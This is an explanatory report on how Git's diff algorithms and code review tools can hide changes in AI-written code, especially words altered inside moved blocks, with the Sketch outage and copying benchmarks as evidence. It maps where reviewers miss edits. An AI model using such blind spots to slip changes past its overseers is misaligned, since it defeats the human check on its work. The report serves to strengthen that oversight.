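# How diff and code review tools limit human oversight of AI-written code changes

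## What is a diff, and why is AI-written code reviewed through one?

A diff is a computed display of the lines that differ between two versions of a set of files. The name comes from a Unix program of the 1970s. Programmers have reviewed one another's work through diffs for decades, because a program may run to millions of lines while a change to it often touches only a few dozen. Since 2025 a growing share of changes has come from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. The people who oversee these agents also work mostly by reading diffs. If diffs show some kind of edit badly, reviewers can miss mistakes in that kind of edit, even when the agent has no bad intent.

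### Commits, hunks and pull requests

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a version control system that saves successive versions of a project and lets people combine their work. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) reports that over 90% of developers use it. The project's folder, with its history, is called a repository. Saving a version creates a commit, which contains a snapshot of every file in the repository, an author, a time, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. People work on separate branches, which are parallel lines of commits, to avoid disturbing the main one. A merge creates a new version that combines two branches.

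Suppose a museum's ticketing program contains this function, and someone asks an agent to raise the full price from 12 to 14.

```
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 12
    if age < 16:
        price = 6
    return price
```

The agent produces this:

```
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 14
    if age <= 16:
        price = 6
    return price
```

Git would display the difference as follows.

```
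@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 def ticket_price(age):
-    price = 12
-    if age < 16:
+    price = 14
+    if age <= 16:
         price = 6
     return price
```

Lines with a minus sign exist only in the old version, and lines with a plus sign exist only in the new one. The other lines are unchanged and help the reader see where the edit is. The whole block is called a hunk, which is a contiguous group of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it. Its header gives the position, which here is five lines starting at line 1 in both versions. If the agent had also edited something two hundred lines further down, the diff would show that edit in a second hunk and leave out the lines in between.

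The agent made the change the user asked for, but it also changed "less than 16" to "16 or less", so sixteen-year-olds now pay the child's price. The diff marks both edits the same way, and only a reader who knows the task can tell which one the user asked for. Most readers would notice the unrequested edit in a hunk this small.

To get the new version into the main code, the author opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for review before the merge. According to *Pull request reviews*, a page in the documentation of the code-hosting site GitHub, reviewers can comment on the changes, request further changes, or approve them as ready to merge.

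### Snapshots without the editing

Git calculates a diff after the code has been written, rather than recording what the author did. Each Git commit points to the full contents of every file, reusing the existing copy of any file that has not changed. Git's official handbook, in a section headed "Snapshots, Not Differences", contrasts this with older systems, such as Subversion, that store a base file and a list of changes to it. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) attributes much of Git's reputation as a confusing tool to the mistaken belief that commits are diffs.

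To save disk space, Git does compress some files by storing them as differences from other files. But as *do we think of git commits as diffs snapshots or histories* (2024) explains, this affects only storage. Git never replays a chain of past edits to reconstruct the current state, and the compressed differences are not the ones a reviewer sees.

Git therefore compares only the two end states when someone asks what changed between two commits. In the museum example, the agent might have replaced one character and added another, deleted the function and retyped it, or rewritten the whole file. All three routes end in the same text and therefore produce the same diff. The route seldom matters much with a human author, because people move code by cutting and pasting, which copies the text exactly. A language model usually has to generate the code again to move it, so it can make a transcription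 error, an unintended change to code it was meant to copy. One such error, a single altered word, caused an outage in 2025 at Sketch, a maker of coding tools.

File renames in a diff are guesses, because Git doesn't record them. When Git computes a diff, it compares the files that disappeared with the files that appeared, scores each pair for similarity, and presents a pair as a rename if the two are similar enough. Lorna's *Git renames are not renames* gives the threshold as 50% and describes a repository full of nearly identical documentation files where, after some directories were renamed, a merge produced changes that existed on neither branch.

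Linus Torvalds, who created Git, defended this design in 2005, and *git file renaming* summarises the argument. People may want to trace anything from a single line to an entire subsystem, so recording file renames would solve only a small part of the problem. And if the tool works out the history when somebody asks for it, the method can improve over time without recording more. This is a good argument for people searching through old code, but it helps a reviewer less, because no later improvement in the method can recover whether a model copied a passage or retyped it.

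Darcs and Pijul, two smaller version control systems, store changes instead of snapshots. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* announces DeltaDB, a system meant to keep the agent's conversation together with the code as it changes. Zed sells a code editor, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) turns evidence from the agent's working process into review questions, each linked to its source, on the grounds that judging an agent's change takes more than judging the final code.

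### From the agent's edit to the merge

An agent's edit command usually names a file, a passage to find and the text to put in its place. The agent can also overwrite a whole file or change it with a general command-line tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could edit files with command-line tools alone, but ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale* reports that Anthropic keeps a dedicated edit command mainly so that users can see and approve each proposed change. An overseer could learn most when approving a change, because the command shows whether the agent replaced one line or retyped forty, and the saved file doesn't record this.

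The author then makes a commit in Git by marking, or "staging", the changes that should go into the next snapshot and saving them. An agent may have tried four approaches and failed a dozen tests before committing, but the snapshot includes none of that history. The commit message may describe some of it, but an agent that makes the commit generally writes the message too.

A diff algorithm then compares the old version with the new one. Most such algorithms treat a file as a list of lines and, as Glodny notes, check only whether two lines are identical. The output is an edit script, a list of deletions and insertions that turns the old version into the new one. Usually more than one script can produce the same result. A moved line appears as a deletion and an insertion, with nothing to connect them.

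The review page displays the result in hunks and omits most of the unchanged code, even though a change can make that code wrong. If another file in the museum's program prints a sign that reads "under 16s half price", that file is now wrong, but it will not be on the page because nobody edited it.

A person then reads or skims the diff and approves the pull request. The approval covers the whole pull request and does not record which hunks the reviewer studied. How much an approval counts also depends on settings, which GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. A person who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, cannot approve the resulting pull request, and Copilot's approvals do not count towards the required number. These rules keep a second human in the process. However, repository owners and administrators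 can merge without any approval, and new code pushed after an approval cancels it only if the project has turned that option on.

Merging can also make the final code differ from what the reviewer approved. If the main branch has not changed since the agent's branch split from it, Git advances the main branch to the version under review. Otherwise, Git performs a three-way merge: it finds the last version that both branches share and applies both sets of changes to it. This produces a new text that possibly no one has read. Glodny found that even a merge with no reported conflict can produce different results depending on the diff algorithm. When two branches add different lines at the same place, Git sometimes keeps both, one after the other, in arbitrary order. Automated tests may catch resulting errors, but the reviewer approved the change before the merged text existed.

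### What review is for

Code review had several purposes before AI agents began writing code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes two at the company: engineers take more care when they know peers will look at their code, and reviewers catch defects, make code more readable and suggest better designs. The paper also calls review a primary means of coordination among engineers who share one very large repository. GitHub's documentation mentions knowledge sharing. Review also creates accountability, because a named person has approved the change.

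Agents change the balance among these purposes. When one person writes code and another reviews it, two people know the code, and the reviewer serves as a second check. The reviewer of an agent's code may be the first human to read it. Social pressure on the author also disappears, or at least shifts to whoever gave the agent its task. Review still serves to find defects and establish accountability, but both now depend on somebody reading the diff.

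Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It describes engineers as now "directing and reviewing" instead of typing code. The company expects people to eventually stop writing code entirely and only review it, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

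Besides being reviewed, a change at Meta goes through automated tests and a staged rollout, and engineers watch the logs afterwards so that they can undo it quickly. These checks catch errors that someone thought to test for or that visibly break something. They will probably miss an error that makes a museum undercharge sixteen-year-olds. For errors of that kind, a reviewer who knows what the change was supposed to do is often the last protection before the code goes into use.

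### How much there is to read

The number and size of changes have grown much faster than the number of people available to read them. At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, the significant lines of code in each change merged by a human rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Meta's engineers call the whole submitted change a "diff" (roughly a pull request) and call merging it "landing". If the two measures cover much the same changes, together they amount to about three times as many lines per developer. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell by an amount not reported in the paper, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

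The rise at Anthropic is steeper. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day "as of September". The second figure looks like a peak. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes a company chart that shows about 1,000 merges per weekday in January, about 3,000 by late May, about 17,000 in early September, and a high of 30,401 on September 9. The increase since January is still more than tenfold. Anthropic also switched during the summer from Git and pull requests to its own source control system and review tool, so merges in September may differ in size from merges in May.

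Even the lower figure is more than people can read. Reviewing 17,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take about 1,400 hours, the full working day of about 175 reviewers. Smaller firms have had a milder form of the same problem. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. By June 2026, at least 82.6% of the new code was attributed to AI.

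Companies have responded by having people read less AI-written code. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team gave up the norm "Humans review everything." Claude now looks for bugs and style problems, and people review where their expertise matters, such as in security-sensitive code. Meta has gone further with a system called RADAR, which can land an agent's change with no human review. The change must satisfy a set of fixed rules, get a low enough score from a model that predicts production incidents, and pass a review by a language model that reads the code. A person can still reject the change during a set delay before it lands. By May 2026, RADAR had landed 331,720 changes. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of others, but RADAR selects low-risk changes, so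 the comparison cannot show whether human reviewers would have done better or worse on the same changes.

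## How does a diff algorithm decide what changed?

A diff algorithm picks one of the many edit scripts that turn the old text into the new one. Most algorithms pick a short one, since a programmer who changes a file usually leaves most of it alone. This works well for small edits in place but less well when code moves.

### The longest common subsequence

Suppose the museum's program has a four-line morning routine. An agent removes the first line and adds an alarm test before the tours start.

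```
Old                    New
1  unlock_doors()      1  lights_on()
2  lights_on()         2  open_till()
3  open_till()         3  test_alarm()
4  start_tours()       4  start_tours()
```

A subsequence of a file consists of some or all of its lines in their original order, though the lines need not be adjacent. The pair `lights_on()`, `start_tours()` is a common subsequence because it is a subsequence of both versions. The longest common subsequence is `lights_on()`, `open_till()`, `start_tours()`. A diff algorithm chooses a common subsequence and treats its lines as unchanged. It marks the remaining lines of the old file as deleted and the remaining lines of the new file as inserted.

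The length of the edit script follows directly. Let N be the number of lines in the old file, M the number in the new file and L the number in the common subsequence. The script deletes N − L lines and inserts M − L lines, so its total length is

D = (N − L) + (M − L) = N + M − 2L.

The file lengths N and M are fixed, so the longest common subsequence gives the shortest edit script. In the morning routine example, D = 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. Myers (1986) used this equivalence in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* to design the algorithm that Git still uses by default.

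A diff is correct if its edits turn the old file into the new one, so any common subsequence gives a correct diff. Even an empty subsequence works, giving a diff that deletes the whole old file and inserts the whole new one. There can also be several longest subsequences. If a file with the lines a, b becomes b, a, the algorithm can keep a and move b, by deleting and reinserting it, or keep b and move a. Both diffs have two operations, and the files don't show which edits the author made.

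### Myers' algorithm, step by step

Myers' algorithm looks for a script with no edits, then one edit, then two, and stops at the first script that produces the new file. It records its progress as a pair of numbers (x, y), where x is the number of lines it has processed in the old file and y is the number in the new one. A deletion adds one to x, and an insertion adds one to y. When the next line is the same in both files, the algorithm moves past both copies without counting an edit. For the morning routine, it starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (4, 4).

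| Edits | What the algorithm tries | Position | Free matches | Position after matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) |
| 1 | one insertion | (0, 1) | none | (0, 1) |
| 1 | one deletion | (1, 0) | `lights_on()`, `open_till()` | (3, 2) |
| 2 | two insertions | (0, 2) | none | (0, 2) |
| 2 | one deletion and one insertion | (3, 3) | `start_tours()` | (4, 4) |

Two routes lead to the last row. An insertion after (3, 2) leads to (3, 3), and a deletion after (0, 1) leads to (1, 1). Both use two edits, and x − y is zero at both positions. The algorithm keeps only (3, 3), which is further along, because no route from (1, 1) can finish with fewer edits. Discarding positions this way saves most of the work. The running time grows with the combined length of the files multiplied by D, the minimum number of edits, so the method is fast when the files are similar.

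The basic algorithm has to store its intermediate positions to print the script as well as its length, and these take up a lot of memory when two large files differ greatly. Myers' paper therefore gives a second version, which searches from both ends until the searches meet and then treats each half as a smaller problem. Git uses this version and, as Glodny found in its source code, adds shortcuts for large comparisons. For example, if the search has gone 256 steps from each end and met a run of at least 20 matching lines, Git may accept that run as part of the answer without checking that it belongs to a shortest script.

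Ties matter more to a reader than these shortcuts do. Here is a diff of a file in which two functions swap places:

```
-function openShop() {
-  unlock();
-}
-
 function openCafe() {
   heatOven();
 }
+
+function openShop() {
+  unlock();
+}
```

And here is another correct diff of the same two files:

```
-function openShop() {
-  unlock();
+function openCafe() {
+  heatOven();
 }
 
-function openCafe() {
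-  heatOven();
+function openShop() {
+  unlock();
 }
```

Both diffs have eight operations and keep three lines, so they are equally good by length. But the first shows a function moving down the file, while the second, which keeps only two closing braces and a blank line, seems to show an author rewriting both functions.

*Myers diff in linear space* (Coglan, 2017) describes how two versions of Myers' algorithm produced different diffs after two functions were swapped in a 14-line piece of C. The basic version kept the seven lines of one function and showed the other function as moved. Git's memory-saving version kept seven braces and blank lines, and marked every line of code in both functions as changed. Both diffs had 14 operations, and the two versions break such ties differently. Neither version can tell a brace from a line that does something.

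Some tie-breaking rules do serve readers. Coglan (2017) notes in *The Myers diff algorithm* that the basic algorithm favors deleting before inserting, because programmers expect to see old lines above their replacements.

### Patience and histogram

Bram Cohen, the creator of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, designed the patience algorithm to avoid matches on braces and blank lines. It first matches lines that occur only once, such as the opening line of a function, on the assumption that these say more about the structure of a program. Coglan (2017), in *The patience diff algorithm*, describes it as a way of cutting two files into smaller pieces before an ordinary algorithm compares the pieces. It has four steps:

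1. Find the lines that occur exactly once in each version, and pair them up. The swapped functions have five: two lines of code from each function, and the blank line. The closing brace occurs twice and does not count.
2. Discard pairs that would put lines out of order. Taken in their old order, the five lines stand at positions 5, 6, 4, 1 and 2 in the new file. The algorithm keeps the longest selection in which the positions rise, which is either 5, 6 or 1, 2. Each of these is the code of one function.
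3. Cut both files at the lines kept, and repeat the first two steps in the gaps. A line that occurs several times in the whole file may occur only once within a gap.
4. Where a gap has no line that is unique on both sides, use Myers' algorithm.

The name comes from the second step, which sorts the positions into piles as in the card game patience. Each number goes on the leftmost pile whose top number is larger, or starts a new pile on the right if there is none. When a number goes on any pile but the first, the algorithm notes the number then on top of the pile to its left. Here 5 starts the first pile and 6 the second. The 4 and the 1 go on the first pile, and the 2 goes on the second, with a note pointing to the 1. Following the notes back from the top of the last pile gives 2, then 1, so the algorithm keeps `openCafe` and shows `openShop` as moved, as in the first of the two diffs above.

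The histogram algorithm also gives priority to rare lines, but they need not be unique. Eclipse JGit's *HistogramDiff.java* (2010), the original code, and Git's documentation both describe it as an extended form of patience. Glodny found that several later accounts disagreed with one another, reconstructed the algorithm from Git's source and concluded that the original description is wrong. The algorithm counts how often each line occurs in the old file. It then goes through the new file, and wherever a line also occurs in the old one, it extends the match up and down until the lines differ. The consecutive matching lines form a region. A region replaces the best so far if it is longer or if its rarest line is rarer. At the end of the new file, the algorithm keeps the best region as unchanged and starts again on the text above it and the text below it.

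This rule can go badly wrong. Suppose the museum's closing announcement is a chime followed by two pauses, and an agent moves the chime to the end. Myers' algorithm keeps the two pauses:

```
-chime()
 wait()
 wait()
+chime()
```

Histogram first finds the region made up of the two `wait()` lines. It then finds `chime()`, which is shorter but occurs only once, so it replaces the region with the chime and cuts the files there:

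```
+wait()
+wait()
 chime()
-wait()
-wait()
```

Patience gives the same result, because `chime()` is the only unique line. Both diffs are correct, but the second has four operations instead of two and shows the line the agent moved as the only unchanged line. If there were two hundred repeated lines instead of two, the first diff would still have two operations, but the second would have four hundred.

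Glodny built an example in which moving one line from the top of a file to the bottom makes histogram mark the rest of the file as changed. A reviewer would have to read what looks like a rewritten file to learn that one line moved. Patience produces the same diff, while Myers' algorithm marks two lines. Histogram also produces the two-line diff when the files are compared in the opposite direction, because it counts line occurrences only in the file it treats as old. Glodny also saw this behaviour in real commits, mostly where a block of code had moved.

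### How often the choice matters

The algorithms agree on most commits. Glodny ran all four of Git's options on 163,974 diffs from the history of Git itself. The fourth option, minimal, is Myers' algorithm without the shortcuts, so it produces the shortest possible diff. The other three produced a longer diff in only 1.5% to 1.7% of cases, and those diffs were about 5% longer on average. The options also differed little in speed, each taking around a tenth of a millisecond per diff.

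Two diffs of the same length can mark different lines. In *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019) compared the Myers and histogram algorithms on every changed file in the histories of 14 Java projects, ignoring whitespace differences. Depending on the project, the number of added or deleted lines differed in 0.8% to 6.2% of files. The position of the marked lines differed in 1.4% to 7.6% of files and in 2.8% to 13.9% of commits. The share is higher for commits because a commit often changes several files, and the researchers counted a commit if the algorithms disagreed on any of them.

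Two of the researchers compared 377 pairs of diffs by hand, all from files for which the two algorithms produced different diffs. They preferred diffs that left unmodified lines unmarked and grouped the changes as the programmer had probably made them. In the 243 pairs that involved code, they rated histogram better in 62.6%, Myers better in 16.9% and the two equal in 20.6%. In the other 134, mostly changes to comments or text files, they saw no difference in 71.6%, and neither algorithm had a clear lead in the rest.

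This is fairly good evidence that histogram is better for code, although it rests on the judgement of two people who were not reviewing the changes for mistakes. The overall gain is small. If histogram were better in 62.6% of disagreements in every project, it would improve the diff for at most about one changed file in twenty.

Myers is nevertheless still Git's default for displaying changes, according to *diff-algorithm-option*, a current page of Git's documentation. Git already uses histogram by default when it merges branches, so a reviewer may read a diff produced by one algorithm while Git combines the branches using another. Histogram may become the default for diffs too. Delpeuch (2025), in *blame*, a message accompanying a change to Git's code, mentions long-standing interest in that switch and says developers had suggested Git 3.0 as an occasion to move towards it.

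### Where a block of changes begins and ends

After the algorithm has chosen which lines to keep, Git adjusts the edges of each group of changed lines. Suppose an agent adds a price for seniors between two existing functions, each of which has the line `@cached` above it. Git could show the addition like this:

```
 @cached
+def senior_price():
+    return 10
+
+@cached
 def child_price():
     return 6
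```

It could also show it like this:

```
+@cached
+def senior_price():
+    return 10
+
 @cached
 def child_price():
     return 6
```

Both versions produce the same new file and add the same number of lines. The group of added lines can slide because the line just above it in the first version, `@cached`, is identical to its last line. Only the second version shows the new function as a unit. In the first, the agent seems to have taken an existing `@cached` line for its new function and added another for the old one.

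Git used to push such groups as far down the file as they would go, with a few exceptions. In *diff*, the message accompanying a change to Git's code, Haggerty (2016) introduced a rule that scores every possible position. Each position creates a boundary above the group and another below it. The rule scores each boundary by the blank lines near it and the indentation of the lines around it, without considering what the code means. It favours boundaries next to blank lines and between lines with little indentation, since these are usually where one function or block ends and another begins.

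Haggerty chose the best position by eye for 6,668 groups from 29 open-source projects, then searched for score weights that reproduced those choices. The previous version of Git had misplaced 65.9% of the groups, and the new rule misplaced 2.2%. The first figure overstates how often ordinary diffs went wrong, because Haggerty mostly picked groups that the competing rules placed differently. The second slightly understates the new rule's error rate, because the final weights were tested on the same groups used to set them. But an earlier set of weights, tuned on about two thirds of the groups, misplaced only 3.0% of the remaining third, so the improvement is real. Git now applies the rule by default.

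The rule can only slide a group past identical lines. It cannot undo a poor match, such as the interleaved diff of the two swapped functions, and it cannot connect a deletion in one place with an insertion in another.

### Two operations, and no move

Myers defines an edit script as containing only deletions and insertions, so each moved line is recorded as one deletion and one insertion. This was a design choice, since researchers had already studied scripts with more operations, including block moves in a 1984 paper by Walter Tichy that Myers cites. Git can colour moved lines after it computes a diff, and newer tools, such as BDiff and those that compare syntax trees, treat a move as a separate operation.

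As a result, a diff can show the wrong block as the one that moved. For example, an author might swap two adjacent blocks, the first with a lines and the second with b lines, with no repeated lines in either block or between them. Both versions then have N = M = a + b lines.

To find L, take any line from the first block and any line from the second. In the old file the line from the first block comes earlier, and in the new file it comes later. A common subsequence has to keep the same order in both files, so it cannot include both lines. It must therefore consist entirely of lines from one block, and the longest one is the whole of the larger block. So L = max(a, b), and

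D = 2(a + b) − 2 × max(a, b) = 2 × min(a, b).

When two adjacent blocks swap places, the shortest edit script always deletes and reinserts the smaller one. Suppose an agent moves a 40-line function above a 6-line function. Recording that move would take 40 deletions and 40 insertions, or 80 operations. Moving the 6-line function down gives the same result in 12, so the diff shows the smaller function moving. The diff would be identical if the agent had moved the smaller function instead. If the blocks are the same length, the algorithm's tie-breaking determines which one appears to have moved.

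This makes no difference to a reviewer who only wants to know what the new file contains, and 12 marked lines are quicker to read than 80. But it matters to a reviewer who wants to know which code the agent handled, because a model that moves a function has usually retyped it, and here the diff shows the 40 retyped lines as untouched. If the model changed a word in one of those lines, the diff would mark that line, and it would be easy to see among the unmarked lines around it. The same change in the 6-line function would be harder to see, because the diff already marks all six lines as deleted in one place and inserted in another.

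Real code has repeated lines, such as braces and blank lines, which can only make the longest common subsequence longer, so 2 × min(a, b) becomes an upper limit on the length of the shortest script. The extra matches don't necessarily help the reader. Glodny describes a commit in Git's own code where Myers' algorithm saves operations by matching a closing brace that belongs to different blocks in the two versions. Histogram deletes and reinserts the brace, which makes the diff longer but keeps the block in one piece, so a reader can see that it moved.

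Minimising the length of the edit script is reasonable for a program that has no information about the author, because it can compute the length from the two files alone. But sometimes a longer script would better show what the author did, most often when code has moved.

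## How can a changed word go unseen in a moved block?

The outage at Sketch, a coding-tools company, happened in July 2025 after a coding agent moved a block of code from one file to another while refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). In the moved copy, `break` had become `continue`. According to Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), this turned a statement that logged an error into an endless loop. A person had reviewed the change before it went live.

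### One word in an error path

The same mistake could happen in the museum's program. This function collects bookings from an outside ticket agency, one page at a time:

```
def load_bookings(agency):
    bookings = []
    page = 1
    while True:
        try:
            batch = agency.fetch(page)
        except ConnectionError:
            # log it and continue with what we have
            log("could not fetch bookings")
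            break
        if not batch:
            break
        bookings.extend(batch)
        page += 1
    return bookings
```

If the connection fails, the function logs the problem, leaves the loop at the first `break` and returns the bookings it has so far. If that `break` were changed to `continue`, the function would go back to the top of the loop with the same page number. It would keep requesting that page, failing and logging the problem until the connection came back. The two versions behave identically while the connection works, so the mistake could go unnoticed for months.

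Sketch's team thought a misleading comment had made the model less likely to copy the code faithfully. The comment in the museum's function could have the same effect. A programmer reads "continue with what we have" as giving up on the remaining pages, but in Python `continue` starts the next turn of the loop. When a model retypes the line below the comment, its input contains both the original `break` and a comment that makes `continue` more likely.

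flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes the team's account of the review. The change was small and the code movement around it was large, so nobody noticed it. The account adds that errors of this kind happened well before language models, but that coding agents make the problem worse.

### Why agents retype code

According to the Sketch account, when a person cuts and pastes a function, any later difference is intentional. An agent usually deletes the old text in one edit and inserts the new text in another, and the model has to write out the inserted text in full.

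A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on everything in its input, and the system picks one. When the model is copying, the token from the original is normally by far the most probable. But the model uses the same procedure to copy as to compose, and no step in it compares the copy with the original.

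An agent can move code without retyping it, for example with a short command that cuts lines 40 to 99 from one file and appends them to another. Sketch responded to the outage by giving its agent a clipboard. But a model with such tools may still write the text out instead of using them, as a large experiment on document editing found.

### How often models miscopy

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a model edits it repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes, subtitles and music notation. Each test starts with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten editing tasks, each with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, one task splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and its reverse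 merges those files back into one in date order.

A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original document, so the researchers could score a model by comparing the document before and after, without writing a correct answer for each task. They wrote a separate comparison program for each kind of document, so that reordering a recipe's ingredients doesn't lower the score, while changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot. Each model did ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and began every edit in a fresh session. Its input also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it did not need.

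All 19 models lost content, and on average half of the document was missing or wrong after 20 edits. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost 19%, 27% and 29%, which average to the paper's headline figure of 25%.

That figure doesn't apply to code. Python was the only domain where most models did well. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98%, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* added that the average loss in Python was under 1%. Laban and colleagues connect the result with earlier evidence that models do best where a program can check their answers during training, as it can with code.

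This is good news for anyone who delegates programming, but it doesn't rule out the Sketch error. A document can score 98% and still contain one wrong keyword. The benchmark also used short files. When Laban and colleagues varied document length across the benchmark's domains, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91% for documents of about 1,000 tokens to 60% for those of about 10,000. GPT 5.2 also did worse on tasks that restructure a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on local changes. Moving code between files is closer to restructuring than to a local change.

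However, about 80% of the total loss came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, not from single-word changes. In many of the other round trips, the model made few or no errors. A reader would have a fair chance of noticing a failure that large. We can't tell from the scores how often a model makes a slip as small as Sketch's.

The researchers also tested four GPT models with a basic agent setup that let them read files, write files and run code. The models lost about six points more on average than they had without these tools. They mostly retyped the files, though the newer model did so less often: GPT 4.1 relied on running code in 10% of cases and GPT 5.4 in 45%. Microsoft Research cautions that this setup does not represent commercial systems, which add their own checks.

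GPT 5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model in the study, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later ones. Final scores rose from 15% for GPT 4o to 72% for GPT 5.4 over 16 months of releases. A different benchmark, *DocOps* (2026), includes the later GPT-5.5, whose pass rate was 72.5% on the easiest document tasks and 23.7% on the hardest. Its tasks and scoring differ from those of DELEGATE-52, so these results cannot show whether copying has improved since GPT 5.4.

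Two studies of refactoring come closer to what happened at Sketch. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents large, multi-file refactorings from open-source projects, and the agents did well when the instructions were detailed. They scored the results using the projects' own tests and automatic checks that unwanted code patterns had been removed and wanted ones added, so a miscopied word in an untested error path could still have passed. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 failed every "Move Class" task, which requires moving a class (a unit of related code) to another place in the project and updating every reference to it. Some or all of these failures may therefore not have involved copying errors.

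No study cited in this report measures how often an agent changes a word while moving code. The rate is probably low for current models, but agents move a lot of code. If a model miscopied one line in 10,000, about one in every 170 60-line moves would contain an error, and a reviewer would have to read around 20,000 marked lines to find each error.

### The size of the diff gives no warning

When an agent moves a 60-line block from one file to another, Git compares each file with its own earlier version, so it can't match the lines removed from the first file with those added to the second. It counts 60 deletions and 60 additions, a total of 120 changed lines, even if the agent copied the block perfectly.

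| What the agent did with the 60 lines | Lines deleted | Lines added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved them intact | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Moved them and altered one | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Moved them and rewrote all of them | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Moved them and dropped one | 60 | 59 | 119 |
| Left them in place and altered one | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When someone moves a block, the diff shows each of its lines as a deletion and an addition, so changing a word in one of those lines doesn't make the diff any longer. If the block stayed in place, the diff would show only the old and new versions of the changed line.

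A dropped line changes the line count, but an agent that also adds an import or a new function header will hide the discrepancy. The strongest models may rarely drop lines anyway. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly left content out, while the best models mostly kept it but got some of it wrong. If this holds for code, reviewers can learn less from the line count as models improve.

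The layout makes the comparison harder too. In an ordinary small edit, the old line stands directly above its replacement. In the 60-line move, 59 other changed lines always separate a line from its copy, along with a file heading and any unchanged lines that Git prints. Near the museum's altered line, the end of the first file's hunk might look like this:

```
-            log("could not fetch bookings")
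-            break
-        if not batch:
-            break
```

A screen or two further down, under the name of another file, the reviewer would find this:

```
+            log("could not fetch bookings")
+            continue
+        if not batch:
+            break
```

Both passages are reasonable code. The second has a comment about continuing and a command to continue, so a reviewer who doesn't know or remember the first won't see anything wrong.

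### When Git recognises a move

Git's rename detection works well when a whole file moves. If an agent renames a 600-line file and changes one word, Git can show one line removed and one added, instead of 600 of each. Git first matches files with identical contents. It then splits the remaining files into small pieces, usually lines, and scores the similarity of two files by estimating how much of the larger one's content also occurs in the other.

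The Sketch account criticizes Git for doing this for whole files but not for parts of them. When a block moves, the file it came from usually still exists, so Git has no deleted file to match with a new one. An optional setting also looks for copies from files modified in the same change, but it still compares whole files. If the 60 lines move from a 600-line file into their own new file, the two files share only about a tenth of the larger one's content, well below the 50% similarity that Git requires by default.

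Git's `--color-moved` option marks moved blocks by changing only the colours of the diff. Git computes the deletions and additions as usual, then searches all files in the diff for deleted lines that match added lines. It shows the matching lines in their own colours instead of red and green. The option is off by default and has several modes.

| Mode | What Git colours as moved | The altered word in the museum's function |
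|---|---|---|
| `plain` | Any deleted line that also occurs as an added line, and the reverse | `continue` stays green, but the deleted `break` looks moved |
| `blocks` | Runs of matching lines with at least 20 letters and digits in total | `break` stays red and `continue` stays green |
| `zebra` | The same runs, in alternating colours where two of them touch | As in `blocks` |
| `dimmed-zebra` | As in `zebra`, with the uninteresting parts of moved runs dimmed | As in `blocks`, and easier to find because the rest is dim |

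The `plain` mode goes wrong because the function contains two identical `break` lines. The agent copied the second one correctly, and Git treats that copy as a match for the first one as well. The other modes require a run of lines in the same order. The first run ends at the log message because the next line differs, and a new one starts at `if not batch:`. The deleted `break` matches a line elsewhere, but on its own it has only five letters, fewer than the 20 required.

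At Sketch, any of the three block modes would probably have shown `break` in red and `continue` in green within a large block in other colours, provided the agent had copied the neighbouring lines exactly. But refactoring often involves legitimate changes. If the agent had also renamed a variable that occurs in 15 of the 60 lines, those 15 lines would have stood out as well, with the mistake among them.

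A change in indentation can remove the colours that mark moved lines. If the agent had moved the museum's function into a class, every line would have gained four leading spaces. Git compares lines exactly by default, so it would find almost no matches and the diff would again show 120 red and green lines. A companion option, `--color-moved-ws=allow-indentation-change`, solves this by ignoring whitespace when it looks for matches, then grouping lines into a block only if their indentation changed by the same amount.

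The 20-character minimum prevents stray braces and blank lines from counting as moves, but it can also make unchanged code look altered. If the agent had miscopied `page += 1`, the error would have separated the function's last line, `return bookings`, from the rest of the moved block. That line has only 14 letters, so Git would have displayed it as an ordinary change.

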